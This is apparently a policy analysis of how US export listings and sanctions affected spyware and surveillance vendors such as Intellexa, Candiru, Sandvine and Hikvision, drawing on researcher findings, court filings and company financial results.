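In July 2023 the US Commerce Department put Intellexa and Cytrox on the Entity List for trafficking in tools for breaking into computer systems, according to Security Affairs' *Predator spyware operation is back with a new infrastructure*. In March 2024 the Treasury imposed financial sanctions on five companies and two people, Dilian and Sara Hamou. It described Hamou as a specialist in moving companies offshore. The government also banned visas for people connected with Intellexa.

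Six months later the Treasury sanctioned five more people and the Aliada Group, a company in the British Virgin Islands. ICIJ's *Notorious Predator spyware firm Intellexa hit with new US sanctions* reported that the Treasury accused Aliada of enabling tens of millions of dollars of transactions. Officials said the Treasury imposed the second round because Intellexa had kept selling spyware after the first.

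The Entity List designation and the Treasury sanctions had different effects on Intellexa's access to American technology. Amnesty International found that the company appears to have used Microsoft Teams extensively for internal communication into 2024, until shortly before the Treasury acted. The designation was by then at least five months old, and had evidently left Intellexa able to use some everyday American software. Vögele argues that sanctions make it harder for such companies to get technology and technical support, and may push staff towards personal devices and informal channels.

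### How researchers count Predator's customers

Most Predator attacks start with a link sent to the target's phone. Opening the link connects the phone to a server that exploits a flaw in the browser and installs the spyware. Anyone on the public internet can reach that server, so researchers can look for others like it by searching for similar configurations and for web addresses registered in the same pattern. For years, these addresses often imitated local news sites.

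Recorded Future follows the traffic to work out who is behind an attack. The server that contacts the phone passes data through a chain of rented machines meant to hide the customer. At the far end of the chain, Recorded Future often finds a fixed internet address in a particular country, which it treats as the customer's own system. The language of the web addresses and the location of apparent victims are further clues.

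The table lists the resulting counts beside the American measures. The mid-2023 figure comes from a leaked training video in which an Intellexa instructor opened a list of customer systems.

| Date | Predator customers visible to researchers | US measure |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | About seven (Amnesty International) | |
| Mid-2023 | At least ten systems (Amnesty International) | |
| July 2023 | | Entity List designation |
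| Early 2024 | At least eleven countries (Recorded Future) | |
| March 2024 | | First financial sanctions |
| August 2024 | At least four groups of servers, three of them active (Recorded Future) | |
| September 2024 | | Second round of financial sanctions |
| December 2025 | Four countries still active and Iraq probably so (Vögele) | Removal of three people |

Recorded Future's *Predator Spyware Operators Rebuild Multi-Tier Infrastructure to Target Mobile Devices* lists the eleven countries, which include Angola, Egypt, Kazakhstan, Saudi Arabia, and Trinidad and Tobago. The methods behind these counts differ, so small changes mean little, but there is no sign that the Entity List designation caused Intellexa to lose customers in the six months that followed.

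### What made the servers go dark

The steepest falls in activity came after security researchers published technical details. On October 2, 2023, the security company Sekoia described Predator's servers, and the number in operation dropped sharply, though no new American measure coincided with the drop. The operators were rebuilding by mid-October and had finished by early January, according to Recorded Future's *Predator Spyware Infrastructure Returns Following Exposure and Sanctions* (2024).

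In March 2024 Recorded Future published its own findings, and the operators took down most of the network at once. The Treasury announced its first sanctions the same month, so we can't separate the two causes by timing. Recorded Future credits both, along with the rising price of exploits. The operators had been registering replacement addresses since January, and the number of servers more than doubled between June 1 and August 1. Much of the new network appeared to serve Angola. The rebuilding sped up about three months after the March report, compared with about two months in 2023, so the sanctions may have slowed it a little, if at all.

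The pattern in September 2024 was similar. The operator in the Democratic Republic of the Congo became inactive about two weeks after Recorded Future exposed it on September 5, and within days of the Treasury's second round of sanctions on September 16. Angola's operator stopped at around the same time and resumed in early 2025. Recorded Future tentatively linked only one shutdown specifically to the sanctions, that of a small group of servers that ran from August to November 2024. The servers possibly belonged to an Eastern European customer and may have been only a test.

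The decline in 2025 was slower. Vögele saw less infrastructure than in 2024, and the customers in Egypt, Trinidad and Tobago, and Botswana stopped communicating with the wider network in March, May and June. Financial pressure on a vendor would produce roughly this kind of gradual loss of customers. Vögele acknowledges that researchers would also see this pattern if customers had moved to servers the researchers could not recognise.

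Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google warns that "several hundred accounts" have been allegedly targeted by Predator* (2025) quotes Google's more pessimistic conclusion that Intellexa was "evading restrictions and thriving". Google has documented 70 zero-day exploits since 2021, meaning attacks on flaws that the software's maker had not yet fixed, and attributes at least 15 of them to Intellexa. That figure measures technical skill over several years, so Intellexa could still be losing customers.

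Google also sent warnings to people in Uzbekistan and Tajikistan, which do not appear among the customer countries in Recorded Future's reports. This suggests that server tracking misses part of the activity, though it does not prove that either state bought Predator, because an operator can attack people abroad. Server tracking also can't reveal a contract's value, how many people a customer targets or why a customer left. Some servers have passed from one customer to another, and since 2023 Intellexa has been moving others behind Cloudflare, a service that masks a website's true location.

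### Better hiding, same business

The evidence is clearer on conduct than on volume. Recorded Future reported a new Predator operator in Mozambique that became active in the first half of 2024, around the time of the first sanctions, and was still active in June 2025. In summer 2025, a human rights lawyer from Pakistan's Balochistan province received a WhatsApp link that Amnesty International attributes to Predator. There is no public sign that Intellexa dropped a customer over human rights or accepted outside supervision.

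Intellexa could have supervised its customers, because in mid-2023 it had a way to see abuse as it happened. In the leaked video, which dates from that time, an instructor connects remotely to a system on a customer's premises and, when a colleague asks, says it is live. Nothing in the recording suggests that the customer had approved the connection. Staff then browse records of attempted infections, including a failed attack on someone in Kazakhstan. Intellexa may have changed its practice since.

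The operators did change how they concealed their activity. They added another layer of machines between the target and the customer, replaced web addresses that imitated news sites with ones made of two random English words, and put up fake error pages and login screens. These steps were a more direct response to exposure than to sanctions. A firm under pressure may prefer hiding to reform because a new server or company costs far less than losing a government client.

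### Candiru's listing and its American investor

Candiru, the Israeli vendor that the United States put on the Entity List together with NSO in November 2021, is now registered as Saito Tech. It took that name before the listing, and Citizen Lab had identified it as the company's current name in July 2021. Candiru had been changing its registered name for years, which makes a firm harder to recognise whatever the motive, but in this case officials knew the name. The Record's *US investors in spyware tripled in 2024* describes Saito Tech itself as on the Entity List since 2021.

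In early 2025, the American company Integrity Partners invested in Saito Tech. *Mythical Beasts* (Graham, Roberts and Bansal, 2025), a study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, calls this a contradiction and a "critical enforcement gap". The gap is in the law itself. The Entity List restricts exports but not investment, so Integrity Partners could invest without evading it.

An investor could also avoid the listing by hiring the engineers and buying the code through a new company. Even the suspended ownership rule might not cover that company, because the investor, not the listed firm, would own it. The business would then regain access to American goods with no change in who uses the spyware or against whom.

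Candiru's case therefore only partly shows whether the restrictions kept up with the business. They covered a name the company adopted before the listing, but they did not keep American capital away. An investor was willing to invest after Candiru had spent more than three years on the list, which suggests the company still had something worth buying.

### Did the spyware market shrink?

Two companies are too few to show what happened to the spyware industry. The Atlantic Council has made the broadest attempt to map it. *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Roberts, Herr and colleagues, 2024) recorded 435 entities in 42 countries. Graham and colleagues extended the record through 2024 and reached 561 entities in 46 countries. The entities include investors, suppliers, resellers and individual executives as well as spyware vendors.

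Most of the increase comes from better searching, not rapid growth. Of the 130 entities that Graham and colleagues added, only 43 dated from 2024. The others were already in business but had gone unnoticed. Fifty-five of the additions were individuals and only four were vendors.

Graham and colleagues rely on company registries, court records, leaks, and reporting by journalists and human rights groups. They warn that registries in Israel, India, the United Arab Emirates and several other places reveal little, so the data are a sample. A decline is especially hard to see because they counted a known entity as active in 2024 if they found no evidence that it was active and none that it had closed. A company that ran out of customers but never filed for dissolution would still appear in the data. The dataset also does not measure sales.

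There is also little evidence that the industry moved. Changes of name and jurisdiction were common in the first edition and about as common in the second. Japan, Malaysia and Panama are new to the dataset, but Japan is there because a local security company partnered with the vendor Cognyte, which is weak evidence that companies are moving to escape sanctions.

The number of American investors in the sample rose from 11 to 31, with 20 new ones in 2024, and the United States overtook Israel as the largest source of investors. These figures count investors, not dollars, and many of the investors may hold stakes in vendors that Washington never listed, as when AE Industrial Partners bought into Paragon. Even so, the increase suggests that blacklisting a few vendors did not deter American investors from the industry as a whole.

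Resellers also weaken listings that name specific companies, because a buyer that goes through a local reseller may never sign anything with the listed company. Graham and colleagues identified ten resellers in Mexico alone, some operating since at least 2011, that sold Pegasus and similar products to government buyers. Their contracts appear to have disguised both the product and NSO's role in supplying it.

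Google's data on zero-day attacks also suggests that the industry still has plenty of technical capacity. Security Boulevard's *Spyware Makers Topped Google’s List of Zero-Day Exploits for the First Time* reports that in 2025 Google attributed more of these attacks to commercial spyware vendors than to state espionage groups. Google counted 90 zero-day attacks in total that year, up from 78 in 2024 but down from 100 in 2023. It can count only the attacks that someone detects, and it can't attribute all of those. Still, the attributions and the new investors together make it unlikely that American measures had shrunk the industry by the end of 2025.

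### Sanctions on people

Because companies are so easy to replace, there is a good case for sanctioning the people behind them. Vögele observes that a core of individuals and facilitators keeps reappearing across the industry's companies. Financial sanctions also automatically cover any company in which sanctioned people together own at least half, including any they start later.

Sanctions may work best on people who also do business outside the spyware industry. The Treasury described Hamou as providing managerial services. The Record's *Treasury removes sanctions for three executives tied to spyware maker Intellexa* notes that Andrea Gambazzi, who was also sanctioned, owned a company that processed the group's transactions. Such work depends on banks and other clients, so a frozen account can cost these people more than Intellexa pays them.

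The removals of December 2025 offer some support for this. The Treasury took Hamou, Gambazzi and Merom Harpaz, a top executive, off its list after they petitioned for reconsideration. It said in an email, reported by Satter of Reuters, that all three had "demonstrated measures to separate themselves from the Intellexa Consortium". Taken at face value, this means the sanctions led them to distance themselves from Intellexa. They had a reason to leave, and a procedure through which leaving could get them off the list. Nothing comparable is on record for Intellexa or NSO as companies.

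However, the Treasury did not publish its evidence. Natalia Krapiva of Access Now said the public deserved to see proof that the three had cut their ties, and warned that hasty removals would lead others to think such conduct has few consequences. Gambazzi and Harpaz had been under sanctions for about 15 months. The bargain required only that the three leave. Customers in at least four countries were still using Predator that month, so other people were evidently keeping it running.

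It is harder to say whether sanctions deter ordinary employees. Vögele describes likely staff in Greece and North Macedonia who handled servers, software and technical support. The Treasury had not named them. The Greek outlet Inside Story reported in April 2024 that several former Intellexa employees had links to three other Greek companies, through which they were allegedly paid. If that is right, some staff kept working under a different employer's name.

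For investors, the type of sanction probably matters more than whether it targets a person or a company. An American who bought a stake in one of the sanctioned Intellexa companies would have broken the law, whereas Integrity Partners could invest in Candiru legally. Putting Candiru under financial sanctions would test this by showing whether its investors stayed, but the US government has not done so.

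Greece has gone further than the United States by bringing criminal charges. The scandal broke in 2022, after a financial journalist and the leader of a centre-left party revealed that they had been targeted with Predator. On February 26, 2026, a Greek court convicted four executives linked to Intellexa, including Dilian, of illegally accessing computer systems, violating personal data and breaching the secrecy of communications. Rijtano (2026), in *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware*, calls it the first criminal conviction of its kind in Europe. The four face up to eight years in prison, but the court suspended their sentences pending appeal. A lawyer for Dilian told the newspaper Haaretz in December 2025 that Dilian had committed no crime.

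The prosecution did not depend on American sanctions. Greece had victims on its soil and Intellexa offices its police could raid, and a foreign government trying to influence a vendor usually has neither. The convictions came too late to explain why Predator activity fell in 2023 and 2024, although the investigation may have contributed to the decline.

Nobody has established who ordered the surveillance, so the case has not reached the buyers either. In July 2026 a lawyer for victims asked prosecutors to reopen a shelved inquiry after Dilian stated in an Israeli court filing that he had sold Predator to the Greek authorities (Carassava, 2026, *Predator Spyware Case Reopening Sought After Founder's Israeli Court Admission*). The same month, eight victims sued Intellexa's Athens company and people they believe are connected with it for €1 million each (The Straits Times, 2026, *Greek wiretapping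 victims sue spyware firm Intellexa for damages*).

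## Sandvine: listed in February 2024, removed in October 2024

Sandvine, a Canadian maker of network equipment, got off the Entity List in about eight months, while NSO and Intellexa remain on it. The US Commerce Department listed Sandvine in late February 2024 and announced its removal on October 21, after the company left 32 countries and promised to leave 24 more. Sandvine's own lawyers, Paul, Weiss, call such a removal "extremely rare" in *Sandvine Removed from Commerce Department's Entity List*.

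### What the equipment did in Belarus and Egypt

Sandvine sells deep packet inspection technology, which internet providers install inside their networks. Data crosses the internet in small packets, each with an address and some content. An ordinary router needs only the address to pass a packet on, but a deep packet inspection device also compares the rest of the packet with known patterns to work out which app or website it belongs to. It can then let the packet through, slow it down, block it or redirect it. Encryption hides the content of most traffic, but the device can often still identify which service someone is using. Sandvine (2025) advertised that its products could sort more than 95% of traffic by application.

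Telecoms companies use such devices to filter out viruses and plan capacity. A government can use the same functions to block a news site or messaging app across a whole country. It can also redirect people who request an unencrypted web page, by having the device send back the address of a different page that tries to install spyware.

McIntyre (2024), in *Inside the wild collapse of Sandvine*, traces the company's history from its start in Waterloo, Ontario, in 2001. Francisco Partners, an American private equity firm that then also owned NSO, bought it in 2017 and merged it with an American rival, Procera Networks. In 2018 Citizen Lab reported that someone was apparently using Sandvine devices to infect computers with spyware in Turkey and Syria, and to send Egyptian internet users' traffic to a cryptocurrency mining operation. The researchers had bought a Sandvine device on eBay to investigate.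 Sandvine called the findings "false, misleading, and wrong", demanded the device back and threatened legal action, which it later dropped.

In August 2020 a state-controlled agency in Belarus used Sandvine's equipment to block social media, messaging apps and news sites during protests over a disputed presidential election. Sandvine gave up its business there after human rights groups and US senators criticised it. It also stopped selling to Russia after the invasion of Ukraine.

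Sandvine stayed in Egypt, however. Bloomberg's *US Blacklists Sandvine for Censorship, Web Monitoring in Egypt* puts the company's sales there at more than $30 million, to buyers including the defence ministry, the telecoms regulator and the state-owned operator Telecom Egypt. In September 2023 Citizen Lab reported that someone had apparently used Sandvine's equipment to try to put Predator, Intellexa's spyware, on the phone of Ahmed Tantawy, a former lawmaker who planned to run against President Sisi.

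A big enough scandal could therefore push Sandvine out of a single country, but exposure had not changed its general willingness to sell to authoritarian governments. That makes the effect of the listing easier to isolate than in NSO's case. Pressure from Canada, Sandvine's home state, is also unlikely to explain the company's change in conduct. Canada could have reached much of Sandvine's business, since about 69% of its customers had contracts with its Canadian company, according to a court ruling reprinted in Canacol Energy's *Book of Authorities* (2025). But Canada controls exports by product category, and none covers equipment like Sandvine's. Ronald Deibert, Citizen Lab's director, told McIntyre that he had pressed Ottawa for years to control such equipment, with little response.

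### Eight months on the list

The Commerce Department listed Sandvine for supplying Egypt's government with technology for "mass web-monitoring and censorship". SecurityWeek reported that the department made a separate entry for each of six countries where Sandvine operated, including Canada, India and the United Arab Emirates. Sandvine traded under one well-known name, so suppliers had no trouble recognising it.

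Within two months of the listing, Salesforce, Microsoft, Zoom, Dell and Intel had cut ties with Sandvine, according to Bloomberg reporting excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Centre's *USA* (2024). Dell and Intel mattered most because many of Sandvine's products contained their components. Microsoft supplied the software on employees' computers, Salesforce the system the sales team used to plan deals, and Zoom the company's daily video calls. But Intellexa apparently kept using Microsoft Teams for months after it was listed.

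A former sales director told McIntyre that in April Sandvine's Dubai office, which ran sales in the Middle East and Africa, was turning away nearly everyone, including existing customers. Elsewhere, customers paused their orders. Gallagher (2024) reported in *Human rights risks amplify financial fallout for surveillance tech firm Sandvine* that some American customers refused even to communicate with the company for fear of breaking the rules, although buying from it was still legal. Sandvine also had finished equipment stockpiled in the United States that it could neither export nor install.

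In June, Francisco Partners left Sandvine to its lenders. It confirmed this publicly only in late August, by which time Sandvine had made mass layoffs. Kovacevic (2024) explains in *Sandvine Corporation et al., CCAA* that the lenders cut the company's debt, then more than $500 million, by about $92 million. On September 19, the company announced its new owners and its plan to leave non-democratic countries. The Commerce Department announced Sandvine's removal from the list a month later.

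Sandvine obtained protection from its creditors in an Ontario court on November 7, 17 days after its removal was announced. McIntyre found in the court filings that the company still owed $431.8 million and expected its 2024 revenue to be half that of 2023. It had 475 employees in late October, about 40% fewer than early in the year, which implies that it started the year with almost 800.

According to the filings, the 56 countries that Sandvine had left or was leaving accounted for about 45% of its 2023 revenue. Losing all of that revenue would not explain the whole fall in 2024, and Sandvine was still serving customers in 24 of those countries. It must also have lost business in countries where it meant to stay.

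Sandvine (2024) blamed the listing for the disruption that led to its insolvency. The company had an obvious reason to blame the listing rather than its owner's borrowing, since its $500 million debt was larger than the $444 million value of Francisco's 2017 deal. With less debt, Sandvine might have survived the year. But it lost suppliers and customers within weeks of the listing, and a company that can't build or deliver its products will struggle to pay interest on that much debt. The listing probably still caused the collapse, and the debt made it happen faster.

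### What Sandvine agreed to change

Sandvine worked out its reforms with the officials who could remove it from the list. The company, now called AppLogic Networks, still publishes a September 2024 statement that describes consulting the Commerce and State Departments. The law firm Paul, Weiss helped it identify changes to its business and governance, and lobbied officials on its behalf. NSO also had lawyers in Washington, but there is no public sign that officials ever discussed with it which changes would be enough for removal.

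Sandvine's most important change was to leave every country classed as non-democratic in the 2023 Democracy Index. The index, published by the research company Economist Intelligence Unit, scores countries on matters such as elections and civil liberties and sorts them into full democracies, flawed democracies, hybrid regimes and authoritarian regimes. Sandvine also consulted the State Department's human rights reports and rankings of press and internet freedom.

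With a published index, the company can't argue for an exception each time a contract is lucrative. But the index rates a country's political system, not what the police or the telecoms regulator would do with the equipment. Poland, where prosecutors have charged nine people over the use of Pegasus, counts as a flawed democracy. Rand Hammoud of Access Now made the same objection when Sandvine came off the list, asking what would stop customers in democracies from abusing the technology. Sandvine's answer was a committee of executives to review business decisions and a programme to monitor misuse in the countries where it remained.

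The table sets out the main commitments and how far someone outside the company can check them.

| Commitment | What the company reports | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Leave 56 countries | 32 left by September 2024 and "over 20" more by the end of 2025 | Little, because it has published no list of countries or customers |
| New owners and board | Lenders took control in 2024 and appointed a new board | The sale, through court records; McIntyre could not establish which creditors were in control |
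| New chief executive | Mark Driedger now holds the post | Yes |
| Board committee and senior adviser on human rights | Both in place | Very little of their advice or its effect |
| Chief ethics and compliance officer | Carol Tate now holds the post | Her appointment, but not which sales the company has refused |
| 1% of profits to digital rights groups | First donation made to an unnamed organisation | No |

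Outsiders can confirm who runs Sandvine much more easily than whom it sells to. The exits are still the strongest evidence that its conduct changed, because they were expensive. A firm that only wanted to look better could have appointed an ethics officer and kept the 45% of revenue. Sandvine also gave the 45% figure to a court, where a false statement would have had consequences.

It is less clear how many of the 32 countries Sandvine left because of the listing. No list of the countries has been published, so the total could include Belarus and Russia, where Sandvine had already stopped selling.

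### Removed before it had left Egypt

When the United States removed Sandvine from the list, the company still had customers in Egypt, where its business had led to the listing. Its contracts with Egyptian government customers ran until March 31, 2025. It set itself a deadline of December 31, 2025 to stop serving its other Egyptian customers and to leave the other countries it was exiting.

Access Now objected to this order of events in *Proceed with caution* (2024), where Michael De Dora, its US policy manager, argued that changes to the Entity List should not rest on promises in a press release like the one Sandvine had issued only a month earlier. The group asked the government to publish criteria for removal and to put companies on probation afterwards, with regular public reports and a return to the list if they failed to comply. BIS's *Commerce Removes Sandvine from Entity List* (2024)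 announced neither criteria nor a probation period, only that the Commerce and State Departments would "closely monitor" the company's progress.

Washington had reasonable grounds for removing Sandvine early. The company was running out of money, and in bankruptcy it could have sold its technology to a buyer that had made no commitments. Millions of people used networks that ran on its equipment, and it said it wanted to leave without cutting off their internet access. Washington could also still threaten to relist the company, because adding a firm to the list takes fewer votes than removing one. However, the administration that negotiated the reforms left office in January 2025, before either deadline for leaving Egypt, and its successor had no obligation to check whether Sandvine met them.

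Sandvine sold its operations to newly formed companies before the deadlines arrived. The Ontario court approved the sale on January 30, 2025, and the business relaunched as AppLogic Networks on March 3. The old Sandvine Corporation remained under court protection. KSV Advisory's *Sandvine Corporation* case page lists orders extending that protection in June 2025 and January 2026.

In January 2026 AppLogic Networks announced that the old Sandvine company, with AppLogic's help, had finished leaving "over 20 non-democracies" on December 31. Sandvine had promised to leave 24 countries. "Over 20" may well mean all 24, but outsiders can't confirm it.

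### The dispute over Egypt

On February 12, 2026, eleven organisations, including Access Now, the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ) and two Egyptian news outlets, wrote to AppLogic Networks. In their letter, published by CPJ as *Addressing human rights abuses and attacks on press freedom facilitated by AppLogic* (2026), they asked for documents proving that the company had left Egypt and an account of any equipment still there. They wrote that Egypt was blocking at least 630 websites and that people harmed by the technology had received no meaningful remedy. The main web address of one signatory, Al Manassa, is still inaccessible in Egypt.

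Carol Tate replied eight days later. According to AppLogic Networks (2026), Sandvine left its government customers in Egypt by the March 2025 deadline and its other customers there by the end of the year. Neither company now does business in Egypt or owns any hardware there. She asked anyone who believed the products were still being misused to report it through an independent third-party helpline. She also wrote that Sandvine periodically reports to the US government on its commitments. Those reports would be the obvious evidence to publish, at least in part, but neither Sandvine nor the government has released them.

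Egypt may have bought devices from another supplier, so continued blocking does not prove that Sandvine's equipment is responsible. The signatories' most specific example is the blocking of the news outlet Zawia3 in February 2025. This happened more than a month before the first exit deadline, so it is not evidence of a breach of the timetable.

More importantly, Sandvine's hardware could still be in Egypt even if the company owns none there, because customers may own the machines they bought. AppLogic Networks says in its reply that customers need a licence for functions such as blocking and redirection, but it does not explain whether those functions stop working on old machines once the licence ends. If they still work, Sandvine could keep its promise to leave while Egyptian censors continued to use its product. Access Now had asked in 2024 for measures to disable such equipment.

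Outside researchers may be able to find out whether Sandvine equipment is still running in Egypt. Deibert said in The Citizen Lab's *Empty Promises?* (2024) that he could see Sandvine installations operating in "a number of very problematic countries" and expected to keep seeing them for a while. A similar search of Egyptian networks after December 2025 would be more informative than another exchange of letters. AppLogic Networks says its products now mark redirected traffic, wherever possible, in ways that reveal both the product and its user. That would help researchers if the machines left behind received the update, but customers without support may not have received it.

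Each side blames the other for the failure to talk. The signatories say the company delayed meetings with Egyptian groups for months and then cancelled at the last minute, citing vague concerns about staff safety. Tate says Access Now cancelled a meeting planned for October 2025 with one of the organisations that signed the letter. They may be describing different meetings.

The company has offered very little remedy. Its annual donation is 1% of profits or $25,000, whichever is larger, so the percentage applies only if profits exceed $2.5 million a year. It has not named the first recipient. Tate's letter commits the company to act on misuse it identifies, but does not mention paying people the equipment had already harmed. The US government did not make compensation a public condition of removal, so the company had little financial reason to offer any.

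Membership of the Global Network Initiative, a body of companies, investors, academics and human rights groups, does not replace inspection either. AppLogic Networks joined as an observer in November 2025. Global Network Initiative's *GNI Welcomes New Observer Member* (2025) describes this as a one-year status that lets a company learn how the organisation's framework operates.

### Did the listing reform Sandvine, or did its creditors?

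Matthew Borman of the US Commerce Department called the removal "a clear example" of how the Entity List can shape corporate behaviour, and Christopher Le Mon of the State Department said it showed that "these tools work". John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab, who is critical of spyware companies' claims of reform, also told Bloomberg that the American approach "packs a punch" (*Sandvine to Exit Dozens of Countries, Replace CEO in Revamp*, 2024).

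A less flattering account is that the listing wrecked a fairly small company that depended on American parts, and that its creditors then did what was needed to recover their money. The lenders had acquired a business that could not buy processors or ship its stock, so they gave up 45% of its former revenue to save the other 55%. This account does not require anyone to have cared about Egyptian journalists. Access Now itself credited investors with leading the change of owners and board.

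The lenders' role explains how the pressure worked, but the listing still deserves credit for the reforms. The lenders took over because the listing had made the old business unworkable, and they chose these reforms because reforms could get the company off the list. Whether they were sincere matters less to a dissident in Cairo than whether the company stopped selling. Their role does help predict which other firms would respond the same way.

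Sandvine was unusually exposed because, though nominally Canadian, it relied on American suppliers for parts and belonged to an American private equity firm, then to new owners that Sandvine's *New ownership group commits new financing* (2024) calls "leading US investment firms". It also had an ordinary business to fall back on, which was helping telecoms companies in democracies manage their networks. NSO's lenders also took over that company, but Pegasus has no comparable use outside surveillance, so they had no harmless business to keep.

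Sandvine's experience may not encourage other owners to reform after a listing. The company did most of what the US government wanted and got its access back, but it was insolvent within three weeks. Francisco Partners had already lost the business by then. A private equity firm considering a similar purchase might reasonably decide to drop risky customers before any listing. It might also avoid American suppliers if it can find others.

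The change has at least outlasted the listing so far. If the company's account is accurate, it finished leaving its non-democratic markets 14 months after the United States lifted the penalty, when a different administration was in office. It has since built its brand around selling only to democracies, so going back would hurt that brand. But in Tate's letter, the rule is to avoid countries that leading indices deem "authoritarian". Read literally, that is looser than the 2024 promise, because the Democracy Index classes hybrid regimes separately from authoritarian ones. The letter also mentions not selling in non-democratic countries at all, so the difference may be careless drafting.

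### Who took over the markets Sandvine left

There is no public account of who replaced Sandvine in the 56 countries. AppLogic Networks says it is the only networking vendor in the world to confine itself to democracies. If this is true, every competitor remained free to bid for the customers the company dropped.

Pakistan is one documented case of a government replacing Sandvine's technology, although it did so before the listing. Amnesty International reported in 2025 that Pakistan had built its national web-monitoring system with Sandvine's technology in 2018 and switched to equipment from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company, in 2023. Geedge does not depend on the US government's goodwill in the way Sandvine did, and a government that can buy from Geedge loses little when a Canadian vendor leaves.

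The number of blocked websites in Egypt does not suggest that censorship became harder. Sandvine's departure may still have cost the authorities money, or the replacement may lack Sandvine's tool for redirecting people to spyware. To find out, researchers would have to identify the equipment that Egyptian networks use now and compare its capabilities with those of Sandvine's equipment.

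## Hikvision, SenseTime and other Chinese surveillance firms

The Chinese surveillance companies that the United States put on the Entity List in October 2019 could not leave Xinjiang as easily as Sandvine could leave Egypt, because leaving would have offended their own government, whose police they supplied there. Some were also far bigger than Sandvine, with a large home market and a state willing to help them.

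### The October 2019 listings

Most of China's Uyghurs, a largely Muslim people, live in the north-western region of Xinjiang. From 2017 the authorities there detained a million or more of them, by common estimates, and filled its towns with cameras and checkpoints. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) named 28 Chinese bodies that US officials held responsible. Twenty belonged to the Xinjiang police, including a police college. The other eight were companies, which the officials accused of "enabling" the repression.

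Radio Free Asia's *US Blacklists 28 Chinese Entities Citing Rights Abuses in Xinjiang* describes Hikvision (more than 34,000 employees) and Dahua (more than 16,000) as leading makers of surveillance cameras. SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu develop artificial intelligence, iFlytek makes voice recognition software, Xiamen Meiya Pico analyses forensic data, and Yixin works in nanotechnology.

The US government did not publish its evidence on each company, but journalists and human rights groups had already documented some of the sales. IPVM, a trade publication on video surveillance, reported in 2018 that Hikvision and Dahua had won projects in Xinjiang worth more than $1 billion. One Hikvision project included cameras at the entrances of more than 900 mosques in a single county. Human Rights Watch found in 2017 that iFlytek had sold voiceprint collection equipment to police in the city of Kashgar.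 SenseTime part-owned a security company in the region. In April 2019 The New York Times reported that Megvii, SenseTime and Yitu were among the suppliers of face recognition that Chinese police used to pick out Uyghurs. Human Rights Watch initially linked Megvii's code to a Xinjiang police app, but corrected its report after finding that the app did not use the code.

The eight companies got nearly the same terms as NSO did two years later, except that officials would decide case by case on a few kinds of goods, such as protective equipment against chemical and biological agents.

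### Cameras that Western governments stopped buying

Hikvision and Dahua faced sales bans as well as input denial. In August 2018 Congress barred US federal agencies from buying their cameras for security purposes. Two years later it became illegal for agencies to sign contracts with companies that use them. The FCC stopped approving new models in 2022. Mullick (2026) reported in *US expands ban on Chinese telecom equipment imports* that the FCC's June 2026 ban on older equipment includes Hikvision's.

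Under the newest American rule, in effect since October 13, 2026, the FCC refuses devices from any manufacturer if they contain smart components made by companies on its Covered List. Smalley (2026), in *FCC bans two devices with surveillance chips linked to Huawei*, reported that the FCC first used the rule against a dashboard camera and a wireless video transmitter with chips from Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon.

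Other governments acted later. In November 2022, Britain told its departments to stop installing cameras from companies subject to China's intelligence law at sensitive sites. An Australian audit counted more than 900 Hikvision and Dahua devices on government premises in early 2023, and ministers promised to remove them. In June 2025, Canada ordered Hikvision to close its Canadian business and stopped buying its products for government use. Hikvision challenged the order in court. All three governments cited their own national security, and none offered to lift its restrictions if the companies stopped working for the Xinjiang police.

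The table shows Hikvision's results alongside the main restrictions. The figures up to 2023 come from its annual reports, those for 2024 come from Quartr's *Hangzhou Hikvision Digital Technology (002415) H2 2024 earnings summary*, and those for 2025 come from a results announcement by Hikvision (2026).

| Year | Revenue (billion yuan) | Net profit (billion yuan) | New restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
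| 2018 | 49.8 | 11.4 | US federal purchasing ban becomes law |
| 2019 | 57.7 | 12.4 | Entity List |
| 2020 | 63.5 | 13.4 | US investment ban |
| 2021 | 81.4 | 16.8 | FCC Covered List |
| 2022 | 83.2 | 12.8 | FCC ban on new models; British restrictions |
| 2023 | 89.3 | 14.1 | Australian removals |
| 2024 | 92.5 | 12.0 | |
| 2025 | 92.5 | 14.2 | Canadian closure order |

Hikvision grew quickly for two years after its Entity List designation, and its revenue in 2021 was 63% higher than in 2018. If losing American parts had crippled the company, those should have been its worst years, when it had to find replacements. It had prepared by stockpiling, and its inventories roughly doubled during 2019.

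Hikvision's growth slowed sharply in 2022, and its profit has not returned to its 2021 peak. Western sales bans tightened in 2022 and may be part of the reason, but China also had long lockdowns, a property slump and local governments that were running out of money. Revenue at the Hikvision division that sells to Chinese public bodies, a market no foreign government controls, fell from about 19 billion yuan in 2021 to about 13.5 billion in 2024.

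Hikvision's sales outside China held up better, rising from about 28% of revenue in 2018 to 29.42%, or 27.22 billion yuan, in 2025. The company reported sustained growth in emerging markets. Sales in other countries therefore more than offset whatever it lost in the countries with bans. Hikvision also relied more on its newer product lines, which brought in 24% of revenue in 2024. In the first quarter of 2026, revenue rose 11.78% from a year earlier and net profit rose 36.42%.

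Dahua fared worse than Hikvision but remained profitable. Its revenue rose from 23.7 billion yuan in 2018 to 32.2 billion in 2024, while its net profit rose more slowly, from 2.5 billion to 2.9 billion. The overseas share of its revenue grew from a little over a third to about half. But Dahua gave up most of its North American business, while Hikvision kept its US subsidiary. Dahua sold Lorex, a consumer camera brand, to the Taiwanese company Skywatch in 2022, and sold its US subsidiary for $15 million in early 2024 to a unit of the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxlink.

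The Biden administration never imposed its most severe measure, full financial sanctions, on Hikvision. In May 2022 the Financial Times reported that the administration was preparing these sanctions, which would have endangered the company's business with banks and customers in many countries. The threat may have influenced Hikvision, but the company announced no change in its Xinjiang work at the time.

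### Leaving Xinjiang early, and leaving it late

The Financial Times reported in April 2019 that SenseTime had sold its stake in a Xinjiang security joint venture with a local company. Press coverage and the prospect of a stock-market flotation probably prompted the sale. The United States still added SenseTime to its Entity List six months later. US officials may have had evidence of other work, but to outsiders, leaving the venture appeared to have brought SenseTime no benefit.

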